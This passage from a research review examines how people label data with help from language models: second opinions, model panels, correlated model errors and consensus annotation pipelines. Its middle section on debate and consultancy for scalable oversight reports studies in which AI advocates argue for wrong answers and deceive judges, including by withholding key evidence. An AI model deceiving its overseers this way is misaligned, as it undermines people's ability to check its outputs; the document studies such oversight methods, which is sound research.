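The first row describes the model in the experiment, and a loss of 1.6 points is small enough that the experiment could have missed it. The second row is hypothetical, because people might trust a better model more and react less to a second opinion. With these two changes in behaviour, second opinions would improve accuracy only if the model was right less than 66% of the time. Lu and colleagues make the same general point that the more accurate the model, the more likely constant second opinions are to lower the accuracy of the final labels.

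A labelling project can make the condition easier to meet by asking people to review only the conflicts. Then p is the share of conflicts in which the first model is right. If the two models are equally accurate, p is 50%, and accuracy improves whenever over-reliance falls by more than under-reliance rises.

The film reviews give a rough idea of how well people do on conflicts alone. When the model disagreed with the workers who agreed with it most often, it was right 57% of the time. Based on the acceptance rates in the earlier table, participants would have chosen the right label in about 58% of these conflicts. That is about as well as they would have done by always siding with the model, so they were poorly equipped to choose between the two labels.

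### Second opinions on request

In their third experiment, Lu and colleagues tried to avoid unnecessary conflicts by hiding the second opinion behind a "Request" button. They hoped people would request it mainly when the model was wrong.

Only 34% of participants used the button to request opinions at least once when the opinions came from the workers who agreed most with the model, and 39% did when they came from those who agreed least. Among all participants who had the button, including those who never used it, under-reliance was higher than in the control group, while over-reliance and accuracy did not differ significantly.

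Those who did ask were not very selective. In the group with the more agreeable workers, they requested an opinion on 51% of the reviews the model had labelled wrongly and 47% of those it had labelled correctly. In the other group, the figures were 43% and 37%. The difference in requests between wrong and right labels was not statistically significant.

The most encouraging result comes from the 31 people who asked at least once for an opinion from the more agreeable workers. The researchers matched each of them with a control-group member of similar background. Over-reliance was 47% among those who asked and 61% among their matches, and under-reliance was not significantly higher. Accuracy was 73% for those who asked and 69% for their matches, a difference that could have been due to chance. When a quarter of the labels are wrong, a 14-point fall in over-reliance would by itself raise accuracy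 by 3.5 points, which is close to the 4-point difference observed.

This comparison was exploratory, and the people who received help had chosen to ask for it. On average, they had less education and less programming knowledge than those who never asked. Matching can correct for such differences, but people who ask for help may also be more careful, and matching cannot identify which members of the control group would have pressed the button if they had had one.

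The benefit also depended on who gave the second opinion. Among the 44 people who requested one from the workers who agreed least, over-reliance fell but under-reliance rose, and accuracy did not change significantly.

### Producing a disagreement deliberately

A project with only one good model could train another to disagree with it. Reingold and colleagues tested ways of doing this on the hotel reviews. Their first model made 38 errors on 320 test reviews.

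In one method, they trained a second model with extra weight on the training examples that the first got wrong. With no extra weight, the models disagreed on 8.7% of the test reviews, and the second model corrected 28% of the first one's errors. With the heaviest weighting, the models disagreed on 14.9% of the reviews and the second model corrected 40% of the errors, but its accuracy fell from 86% to 83%.

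The heaviest weighting produced about 20 more conflicts, of which only 4 or 5 exposed an error by the first model. The first model's share of wins rose from about 61% to 68%. Reviewers could catch more errors, but they would also see more conflicts in which the first label was right.

A more extreme method can produce an opposing answer for almost any review. The researchers added the review to the training data, labeled with the opposite of the first model's answer, and trained a new model. Shrinking the rest of the training set gave that one example more influence. With 320 training reviews, the new model gave the opposite answer 91% of the time and was still 84% accurate on the test set. With 160, it did so 99% of the time and was 78% accurate.

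The new model's general accuracy can be a misleading guide to how often its opposing labels are right. If the first model is right 88% of the time and every one of its labels gets an opponent, the opposing label is right only 12% of the time. For reviewers' accuracy to improve, over-reliance would have to fall by more than seven times as much as under-reliance rises. A reviewer who did not know that every label gets an opponent might reasonably, but wrongly, take the conflict as a sign that the first label was doubtful.

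Such a display might still encourage people to consider the opposite. But reviewers would need to know that the system produced the opposing answer because it was instructed to. Reingold and colleagues did not test these manufactured disagreements on people.

### Panels of three and five models

Tsuchiya and Baba studied how people respond to advice from more than two models. In their first study, 260 people each made 50 predictions about income, reoffending or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They made each prediction themselves before seeing advice from one, three or five models. Every model was right on 35 of the 50 cases, and its advice came with a short explanation written by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

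In two of the tasks, people were more accurate with three models than with one. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% in the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% in the dating task. The number of models had no significant effect on predictions about reoffending. Five models were not significantly better than one in any task.

People reacted strongly to how the panel split. The table shows the income results for cases in which the participant's first answer differed from the majority's. Its last column is calculated from the models' 70% accuracy, assuming that their errors are independent.

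| Division of the panel | Switched to a right majority | Kept a right first answer against a wrong majority | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 0 | 90% | 21% | 93% |
| 2 to 1 | 46% | 60% | 70% |
| 5 to 0 | 99% | 20% | 99% |
| 4 to 1 | 80% | 51% | 93% |
| 3 to 2 | 31% | 68% | 70% |

When a panel of three split, people kept far more of their correct answers, but they also missed about half of the corrections they would have accepted from a unanimous panel. Their final accuracy on these cases was 51% when the panel split and 57% when it was unanimous. The pattern was similar for the other two tasks. With a split panel, for example, people predicting reoffending kept 75% of their correct answers instead of 42%, but switched to a correct majority answer in 31% of cases instead of 54%.

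Much of this behavior is sensible. If the models make independent errors, the strength of the evidence depends only on the size of the majority's lead, so votes of 2 to 1 and 3 to 2 are equally strong evidence. People were much less willing to follow either of these than a 4 to 1 or unanimous majority. The models in the experiment shared some errors, so their majorities were probably less reliable than this calculation suggests, but ranking the majorities by reliability should give much the same order.

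Tsuchiya and Baba found that when five models split 3 to 2, people's final answers were no more accurate than their first ones. They attribute this to hesitation and confusion, but switching to the majority's answer may also have offered little benefit. Participants' first answers were right 64% of the time on average. If the majority is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent of the participant's, it is right in only about 57% of the cases where the two disagree, so switching is barely better than staying.

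However, the same calculation applies to a 2 to 1 split, where accuracy did improve in all three tasks. Confusion may therefore have played some part when five models split. The experiment also had only about 30 people per task, so it could have missed a small improvement.

Two features of the design limit what we can conclude from these results about pairwise choice. First, people had already answered, and because there were only two possible answers, anyone who disagreed with the majority of a split panel still agreed with at least one model. That may have made it easier to keep a first answer, right or wrong. Second, the panels split only on cases where the models happened to disagree. Those cases were probably harder, so comparing split with unanimous panels partly means comparing hard cases with easy ones.

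People also became more confident in their answers after seeing a unanimous panel of three, and less confident after seeing a split one. In the film-review experiment, by contrast, people who saw the most conflicts were more confident in their correct answers than people who saw only the model's label. One possible reason is that the film reviewers had not already committed to an answer that a conflict could make them doubt.

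In a second study, Tsuchiya and Baba gave the three models human faces, names and a conversational style, which had no detectable effect on accuracy or reliance. As with the stated source of second opinions on film reviews, the advisers' apparent identity seems to have mattered less than their answers.

### Conflicting themes in public comments

When labels are open-ended rather than limited to two options, it can be unclear whether two models disagree. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, studied this with 1,260 public comments on a US rule about what shops must stock if they accept food-assistance benefits. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium.

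The models averaged 93% to 96% accuracy at telling whether a comment supported or opposed the rule, judged against 150 comments that people had labelled. They differed much more when they named each comment's main argument in their own words. Mistral Medium produced an average of 137 different themes, and GPT-5.4 produced 237. Some of these differences may be only in wording, so a reviewer choosing between "food access" and "availability of healthy food", for example, may be choosing between two wordings of the same theme.

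The researchers also gave the four models a fixed list of 17 categories devised by human experts. With this list, the models never gave three or four different themes for the same comment. Najera and colleagues argue that the list suppressed these disagreements without resolving them. A project that uses such a list will send fewer conflicts to its reviewers, even if the comments are no easier to interpret.

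To see how a person would use the models' labels, the researchers chose 40 comments. The models agreed on some and disagreed in various ways on the others. One annotator first labelled all 40 without seeing the models' labels. The annotator then saw every label the models had proposed for each comment, each with a supporting quotation, and could keep the first label, adopt one of the models' labels or write a new one.

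When the annotator changed a label, the new one often expressed an idea that none of the models had proposed. The disagreement may have prompted the annotator to rethink the comment, but a second reading without any labels on the screen might have had the same effect. A form that offered only the models' labels would have prevented these revisions, as would a blind tiebreaker's form that listed only the two earlier answers.

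The study had no group that saw only one suggestion, and nobody established which labels were right, so it cannot show whether the annotator's revised judgments were better than the original ones. But it shows that a reviewer given several labels may decide that the best one is not among them.

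## Two opposed arguments compared with one advocate

People who skimmed film reviews and then chose between two labels without explanations did little better than if they had always chosen the model's label. A model can also generate an argument for its label, and two models with different labels can generate opposing arguments. Researchers have tested whether such arguments help people find the right answer, mostly to learn how people could supervise AI systems with more knowledge than they have.

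### How debate and consultancy work

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems through debate, in which two opposed advocates argue before a judge. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, so that the honest side would usually win.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, compared debate with consultancy, in which a single advocate argues for one answer, right or wrong. Their sessions went as follows:

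1. The judge reads a question about a science-fiction story and two possible answers, but cannot read the story. The judge then says how likely each answer is to be right.
2. In a debate, two advocates who can read the story argue for different answers. In a consultancy, one advocate argues for an answer that the experimenters pick at random.
3. Advocates can quote short passages, and the software marks genuine quotations. A consultant may write twice as much per round as each debater, which gives the judge similar amounts to read in both formats.
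4. The judge asks questions and updates the probabilities, then either stops or pays a small penalty for another round.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. Debate similarly resembles pairwise choice, but neither comparison is exact.

| Format | Answers the person sees | Arguments the person sees |
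|---|---|---|
| Verification | one | usually none |
| Consultancy | two | for one answer |
| Pairwise choice | two | usually none |
| Debate | two | for both answers, usually with rebuttals |

The judge in consultancy already knows the alternative answer. Comparing consultancy with debate therefore shows what a second argument adds, but gives little evidence about the effect of a second label.

### Experiments with human judges

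Michael and colleagues had 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, act as both advocates and judges. With human advocates, judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4. When GPT-4 argued instead, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, with no detectable difference between the formats.

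The likely reason is that GPT-4 was bad at deceiving the judge. When arguing for the wrong answer, human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time and GPT-4 only 13%. In 52% of the human consultancies that ended in a mistake, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant who was hiding it. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence, so an opponent helps most when a lone advocate would be good at hiding it.

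The result with human advocates is not very secure. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The researchers also began collecting debates months before they introduced consultancies, and the group of participants changed during that time.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found a similar gap with AI advocates. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the system kept the one that a model rated most persuasive. The 21 human judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions about stories they could not read. They were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies, while people who saw only the question and the two answers were wrong about 40% of the time. Judges who just read a finished transcript were as accurate as those who could question the debaters. A fixed pair of arguments would also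 be much easier to add to a labelling form than a conversation.

Judges had no reason to hold an opinion about an unfamiliar story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested people who already held opinions, recruiting 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged whether factual claims about the disease were true, before and after three rounds with either one GPT-4o advocate (consultancy) or two opposed ones (debate). Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in consultancies. For people with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15 percentage points higher in debates than in consultancies. For sceptics it was about 5 points higher, a difference that could have been due to chance.

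The small overall change in consultancies hides large movements in both directions.

| Consultant's position | Sessions | Judge right before | Judge right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, and the same as the judge's | 135 | 100% | 90% |
| Right, and opposed to the judge's | 83 | 0% | 75% |
| Wrong, and the same as the judge's | 90 | 0% | 19% |
| Wrong, and opposed to the judge's | 140 | 100% | 49% |

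Consultants arguing for the right answer persuaded judges to abandon about 62 wrong answers, while those arguing for the wrong answer persuaded them to abandon about 71 right ones. Judges with mainstream views abandoned a right answer in 23% of consultancies and 9% of debates. The judges had all answered before hearing any argument, so these figures may not apply to reviewers who see a suggestion from the start.

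The most recent experiment used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and obscure scientific topics such as 3D-printed organs. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) divided 507 people among five conditions. Among those who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. Among those who judged a consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

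This is weaker evidence for debate than it first appears. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its rise may be a return to that level. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, too few to rule out chance as the reason for the nine-point gap in final scores. Other participants, who read a debate before a group discussion, started just above 50% and improved from 52% to 63% before the discussion began, but that gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

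### Comparison or rebuttal

A debate gives the judge a second argument and also lets each side attack the other. A labelling tool could easily show two short justifications, but rebuttals would take longer to generate and read, so it matters whether any benefit comes from the second argument or from the rebuttals.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) compared two opposed arguments with a single advocate, using 433 questions about stories. The advocates were versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model. The judge was also a model, a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts from the two earlier story experiments.

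| Format | What the judge saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side's argument | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side's argument separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides' arguments together, with no rebuttals | 75% |
| Debate | Both sides' arguments, with rebuttals | 77% |

Seven points of the nine-point gap in accuracy between single consultancy and debate appeared without any rebuttal. Rebuttal may not explain the other two either, because the debaters had trained against an opponent and the consultants had not. During training, debaters learned to quote the story more, while consultants came to repeat themselves. Debates with one round, in which nobody could reply, were as accurate as those with two.

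Human judges might get more out of a rebuttal than this model did, but a rough calculation from the COVID-19 experiment suggests that they do not need to for debate to help them. Judges there sided with about 84% of the consultants who were right and 63% of those who were wrong, which corresponds to a sensitivity, d, of about 0.67. If the two sides' arguments vary independently in strength, a person with that sensitivity who picks the better argument will be right Φ(0.67/√2), or 68%, of the time. Judges who saw debates were right 70% of the time. Comparing two arguments could therefore account for nearly all of debate's advantage in that experiment, although the calculation treats judges with very different opinions as if they were one person.

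### Judges who can read the text themselves

In the story experiments, the arguments quoted a text that the judge could not see. A labeller normally sees the whole item, and debate has worked much less well when judges could see everything.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to answer a question about a story of about 5,000 words. All could search the story. Some also saw quotations that professional writers had chosen to support each answer, and some saw the quotations and a written argument for each answer. Workers were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and quotations, and adding the arguments did not help.

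The arguments in that experiment did not respond to each other, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They also gave judges five minutes and kept only the 16 who performed best in a trial. When judges had little incentive to abstain, they were right 74.8% of the time with the quotations alone and 72.2% of the time when they also saw the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that was not significant.

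Khan and colleagues saw a similar pattern when a model was the judge. The model was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with quotations and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. The evidence an advocate points to seems to be the useful part of its case, and the arguments around that evidence can make a wrong answer more attractive.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on a wider range of questions, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. All the judges were models, most of them weaker than the advocates. Debate beat consultancy on every task. When the advocates could read an article that the judge could not, debate also beat letting the judge answer alone, though judges that could read the article did better still. When judges and advocates had the same information,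 debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

People judging COVID-19 claims and scientific topics also improved after debates, so debates can help even when no text is hidden from the judges. But the advocates in those debates knew far more than the judges. Labellers who mark ordinary film reviews as positive or negative do not have that disadvantage. Arguments are more likely to help them with long documents they will not read in full, or with items that need specialist knowledge, such as the rules for counting greenhouse gas emissions, which most reviewers of company reports could not apply correctly.

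### When the advocate is usually right

These results are hard to apply to labelling, mainly because the consultants were wrong half the time, whereas a labelling model proposes its highest-probability answer, which is usually right. Michael and colleagues chose the 50% error rate to represent a worst case and to make the two answers equally likely, as they are in a debate. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this rate makes consultancy an easy format to beat.

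The COVID-19 results give an idea of how much this matters. If judges kept siding with 84% of right consultants and 63% of wrong ones, then a consultant who was right a proportion p of the time would leave them with

accuracy = 0.84p + 0.37(1 − p)

The accuracy of debates would stay at 70%, provided that judges did not know which answer the model preferred.

| How often the consultant is right | Accuracy after consultancy | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy from always agreeing with the consultant |
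|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 70% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 79% | 70% | 90% |

With a consultant who is right 90% of the time, consultancy beats debate by nine points, and always agreeing with the consultant beats both. Real judges would probably also trust such a consultant more, which would move their accuracy closer to 90%.

Even a single advocate that is usually right would not beat debate in every experiment. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 as the single advocate, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer but only 74% if it argued for the right one. If the same judges had faced a version of GPT-4 that was right 90% of the time and had stayed just as suspicious, they would have rejected enough good advice for their accuracy to drop to about 75%, slightly below the 78% for debates.

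Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, came closer to the conditions of real labelling. They had 80 online workers check claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. One group saw a verdict and an explanation from GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose verdicts were right 78% of the time. A second group saw two explanations from the same model, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. A third group saw passages from Wikipedia.

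| What workers saw | Accuracy when the single explanation was right | Accuracy when the single explanation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One explanation, with a verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |

Arguments for both sides cut over-reliance by 21 points and raised under-reliance by 14. For a model that is right 78% of the time, accuracy changes by 0.22 × 21 − 0.78 × 14, a loss of about 6 points. The same changes would have improved accuracy only if the model had been right less than 60% of the time.

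Part of this loss arises because workers who saw both explanations did not see which answer the model had given when asked directly, and that answer was right nearly four times out of five. A display could present both arguments and also show which label the model preferred, though that label might then anchor workers again.

Reading the Wikipedia passages protected against the model's errors about as well as reading the two explanations, and gave better results when the model was right. It took two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for the single explanation.

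In *Confirmation bias* (2025), evaluators knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. Across two studies, the review formats tested had no overall advantage, but in one study, arguments for both answers made people more accurate when the model was wrong.

Kenton and colleagues, who used models as judges, also let the advocate choose its side, as a labelling model does. In consultancy, judges were equally convinced whether the advocate had chosen the right or the wrong answer. When another copy of the advocate argued against its choice, judges did slightly worse if the choice was right and much better if it was wrong. Si and colleagues found the same trade-off in people, but with a smaller gain relative to the loss.

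### Persuasive errors and speaking order

A second argument can also mislead readers. One of the claims that Si and colleagues used was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins, when he actually ranked fifth. When prompted to argue that the claim was true, GPT-3.5 Turbo generated a paragraph that gave his rank as third and attributed this to Wikipedia. Readers then had two confident paragraphs that contradicted each other on a single fact, and some believed the wrong one.

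The model often argued badly for the wrong side, which helped people. In 27% of the reasons workers gave for their decisions, they said both explanations ended up supporting the same answer. A more capable model would be less likely to make this mistake, so the old results may overstate how easily people can spot the weaker case today.

Better advocates need not make debates less accurate, however, because the honest side improves too. When Khan and colleagues selected more persuasive arguments, model judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. Human judges were also less accurate when weaker models debated. The advocates could show the judge quotations that software had checked against the story. Khan and colleagues warn that, without verified evidence, the dishonest side could invent a story that the judge cannot disprove. In labelling, reviewers can check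 the arguments against the text itself, but only if they go back to it.

The order of speaking can matter too. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own* (2025), which used a model as the judge, Carro and colleagues found that taking turns can favour the second speaker. The second speaker can answer the first, who has to wait a round to reply. In their later study, they therefore had both debaters write at the same time and showed each debate in both orders. Two labels shown without arguments give neither side this advantage, and the greater worry is that people will favour the label they read first.

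Khan and colleagues found that an answer's position barely affected human judges who had a transcript to read. It had more effect on people who saw only the question and the two answers. These people could not read the story and were largely guessing, much like a reviewer who chooses between two labels after a glance at the text.

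## When models agree on an error or neither answer is right

A reviewer who compares labels from two models, with or without arguments for them, can pick the right label only if one of the models gave it. Both models may give the same wrong label, in which case there is no conflict and, in many projects, nobody reviews the item. Or they may give different wrong labels, in which case the reviewer sees a conflict but both options are wrong. If there are only two possible labels, only the first problem can occur.

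### How shared errors limit what reviewers can fix

Suppose two models each label 1,000 film reviews as positive or negative, and each gets 100 wrong. The project accepts every label they agree on and sends the conflicts to a reviewer, who picks the right label 70% of the time. If the models' errors are independent, the second model will be wrong on 10% of the reviews that the first gets wrong, so they will share 10 errors. The table compares this with a case where they share half their errors.

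| | Independent errors | Half of the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that both models make, which nobody sees | 10 | 50 |
| Errors that only one model makes, which cause conflicts | 180 | 100 |
| Conflicts that the reviewer settles wrongly | 54 | 30 |
| Errors in the final labels | 64 | 80 |

One model's labels would contain 100 errors without review, so the reviewer helps in both cases, but removes 36 errors in one and only 20 in the other. In general,

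final errors = s + 2(e − s)(1 − r)

where e is the number of errors each model makes, s is the number they share and r is the share of conflicts that the reviewer settles correctly. Even a perfect reviewer would leave the s shared errors in place. If r were 58%, roughly the rate estimated earlier for people who skimmed film reviews, 86 errors would remain with independent models and 92 with half of the errors shared.

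Real reviewers may well fall short of 70%. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* compared 13 language models and found that the models disagreed much more on texts that people also disagreed about. Reviewers who settle conflicts between models therefore tend to get the items that people find hardest, including some with no single right label.

Shared errors also reduce the number of conflicts, which makes the models look better than they are. Two models with about 53 independent errors each would also produce 100 conflicts but share only about 3 errors. A project leader who counts conflicts cannot tell these models from the pair with 50 shared errors.

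A reviewer who verified all 1,000 labels from one model would see every error. But if they accepted 60% of the wrong labels and rejected 2% of the right ones, 78 errors would remain after 1,000 decisions (60 missed and 18 introduced). Reviewing only the conflicts leaves 80 errors after 100 decisions, even when the models share half of their errors.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

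Half is a realistic figure for some of the best models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had language models judge which of two responses to a prompt was better, a task with two possible labels. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, each judged 91% to 93% of 400 pairs correctly. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones.

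If two models have the same error rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, the second model also makes a share p + ρ(1 − p) of the first model's errors. When p is 10% and ρ is 0.56, that share is about 60%. In the film-review example, reviewers would not see 60 of the errors, and 84 would remain after review.

Adding more models helps less than it seems to. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges would provide as much information as n correlated ones:

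effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The effective number for the three models above is 1.4. A panel of ten judges, made from five smaller open-weight models with two kinds of prompt each, had an average correlation of 0.21 and an effective number of 3.5.

The smaller models shared few errors with the leading ones, with an average correlation of 0.07. Even so, having a reviewer settle conflicts between a strong model and a weak one could leave more errors than using the strong model alone. The leading models averaged 89% accuracy, and the smaller ones averaged 66% when they compared the responses directly. At those rates, a typical pair would share about 48 errors in 1,000 items and disagree on about 354. The stronger model would be right in 82% of the conflicts. A reviewer who was right in 70% of them would leave 154 errors, including the shared ones, compared with 110 from the stronger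 model alone.

When there are more than two labels, it also matters whether two wrong models choose the same wrong label. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On HELM, with 71 models, pairs that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

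Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, regardless of company. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

More recent tests have found even closer agreement. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), when two models both answered a question about an image incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the figure was 87%. The tests differ in subjects and answer options, so the numbers do not establish a trend.

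Part of the overlap comes from the questions, because a tempting wrong option attracts many models. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for this by estimating how strongly each question's wrong answers attracted other models. Pairs of their 38 models still shared more wrong answers than those estimates predicted. The excess was about half as large for the pairs whose writing was least alike, measured by how well a compression program could exploit patterns common to both. A project could use a compression test like this to choose models, although even the least similar pairs shared more wrong answers than predicted.

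Mistakes in the answer key can also look like shared errors, since two models that answer correctly will both be marked wrong. Suppose the key used by Hossain and colleagues was wrong on 2% of items and the leading models answered all of those items correctly. Two models with 80 apparent errors each per 1,000 items, about 48 of them shared, would then have 60 real errors each and share about 28, which is still nearly half.

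### When both labels are wrong

When two models give different wrong labels, their disagreement at least alerts the reviewer. Suppose again that each model mislabels 100 of 1,000 items and that both are wrong on 50 items, but that there are now many possible labels. The table applies the three measured rates of agreement to those 50 items.

| How often two wrong models give the same label | Wrong labels that pass unseen | Conflicts in which neither label is right | All conflicts |
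|---|---|---|---|
| 42% (Hugging Face) | 21 | 29 | 129 |
| 60% (HELM) | 30 | 20 | 120 |
| 87% (Colombian law) | 44 | 6 | 106 |

At the HELM rate, neither label is right in 20 of the 120 conflicts. A perfect reviewer who had to choose one of the two labels would leave 50 errors, while one who could enter a different label would leave 30. The more often the models agree on an error, the less changing the form can help, because more of the errors never reach the reviewer.

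### Sending only the conflicts to people

In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) relabelled the 50,000 photographs that developers use to compare ImageNet classifiers. They used image classifiers to suggest new labels, and kept the old label without review where all the classifiers agreed with it. That left 24,889 photographs for people to check. Five people saw each photograph with up to eight candidate labels at a time, and answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" to each label.

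This procedure could not correct a wrong label on any of the other 25,111 photographs. Agreement between the models and the old labels was also weaker evidence than it might seem, because the classifiers had learned from ImageNet's training photographs, which people had labelled in the same way. Beyer and colleagues found signs that the models had learned the biases of that process. For example, photographs labelled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that picked at random from the labels that fitted would have matched the old label about 30% of the time, but two of the best models matched it 71% of the time.

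The researchers chose six of their original 19 models by checking suggestions against the judgements of five experts on 256 photographs. The six models' suggestions included 97.1% of the labels the experts considered correct. But the experts had worked from labels suggested by the 19 models, so the check could not reveal a correct label that every model had missed.

After combining the reviewers' answers, Beyer and colleagues had no acceptable label for 3,163 photographs, about one in eight of those that people reviewed. A form that required a choice would have given all of them a label, which suggests how often a forced choice might have gone wrong. The right label was not necessarily missing each time, because some reviewers may have been unsure, especially about animal breeds.

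Projects with language models can also miss errors on which models and annotators agree. For *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025), researchers reread 46 texts on which models had disagreed with the original annotators, and found that the annotators had made some of the errors. The researchers warned against raising the models' scores on this basis because they had not reread the texts on which models and annotators agreed, though they guessed that errors there were very rare.

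Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study of Scalable Content Annotation Using Multi-LLM Consensus*, measured errors among labels the models agreed on. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 classified code files, and people reviewed files when the models disagreed or were not confident enough. When the task was to sort web-development code into five categories, people reviewed a third of the files and labeled all of them correctly. The models' unanimous labels were wrong 8.5% of the time, and these errors account for nearly all the errors in the final data. When the models had to propose their own categories, 16.4% of unanimous labels were wrong.

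The true rates may be higher because the developers who wrote the answer key could use AI tools, so the key may repeat some of the models' mistakes. The results for the open-ended task are also inconsistent, because the accuracies reported for the automatic and reviewed labels imply about 92% overall, but the paper gives 85.5%.

In *Reliable Annotations with Less Effort*, Tavakoli and Zamani (2025) used the models' stated confidence, rather than conflicts between their labels, to decide which labels needed human review. Four models rated the questions that a search engine asks to clarify a query. The system accepted the majority label if the models' average confidence was high and their confidence levels were similar, which reduced human work by 24% to 45%. It could still accept a wrong label if all four models were confident in the same error.

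The researchers simulated human review of the remaining items in that experiment by copying labels from the answer key, so the reviewer could never choose wrongly. In the task with the largest saving, 55% of the system's labels were copied from the key, which guaranteed a large improvement over the models alone. The result shows how much work the system could save, but gives little evidence of how accurate its labels would be with real reviewers.

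### One surname, two failures

Yi (2026), in *Double Triangle Annotation*, used two pairs of models to try to catch errors that a single pair would miss. The models transcribed French medical directories from 1887 to 1906. One pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-VL, and the other was Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4. If the models in a pair agreed, the system accepted their text. Otherwise, a person settled the conflict. The system then compared the two pairs' transcriptions and sent any remaining differences to a final reviewer.

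On a test page with 76 entries, which the models split into about 380 fields such as names and addresses, only 0.3% of the words were wrong at the end. One error was in the surname Taibout, which the printer had split across two lines with a hyphen after "Tai". For one transcription, Claude and Qwen both read "Taitbout", so nobody reviewed it. For the other, Llama read "Taitbout" and Grok read "Taihout", and the person who reviewed the conflict chose "Taitbout". The two transcriptions then matched, so the wrong name passed the final comparison.

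The person could see the scanned page and type a correction, so the form did not force the mistake. The two suggestions may have encouraged it, but the print was hard to read, and someone without suggestions might have made the same error.

Yi argues that models with different designs are unlikely to make the same mistake, but acknowledges that poor print can mislead every reader in the same way. A spot check of 60 agreed fields in the larger dataset found no errors, but with a sample that small, the error rate could still be up to about 5%. Yi also says that showing reviewers two conflicting outputs instead of one suggestion reduces anchoring. The study did not test this, since no reviewers saw a single suggestion for comparison.

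### Looking for errors behind an agreement

Using more models does not remove the problem. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four language models answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems, and all four gave the wrong answer to 172 of them. A project that trusted unanimous answers would have kept all of these errors.

*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) tested a way to find such errors. A system produced eight candidate answers to each question in several sets of medical questions. When all eight agreed, they were wrong 13% to 22% of the time on three of the sets and 79% of the time on a much harder one. The researchers then retrieved evidence against each unanimous answer and asked again. On the three easier sets, 14% to 27% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 3% to 6% of the right ones. The evidence mattered, because merely instructing the model to play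 devil's advocate changed none of 746 answers.

A project could send the answers that change to a reviewer. If 134 of 1,000 unanimous answers are wrong, the rate on one of the sets, these figures imply that the reviewer would receive roughly 19 to 36 wrong answers and 29 to 48 right ones. Errors would be much more common in this sample than among the unanimous answers as a whole, but about three quarters or more of the errors would not reach the reviewer.

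### Letting reviewers answer "both" or "neither"

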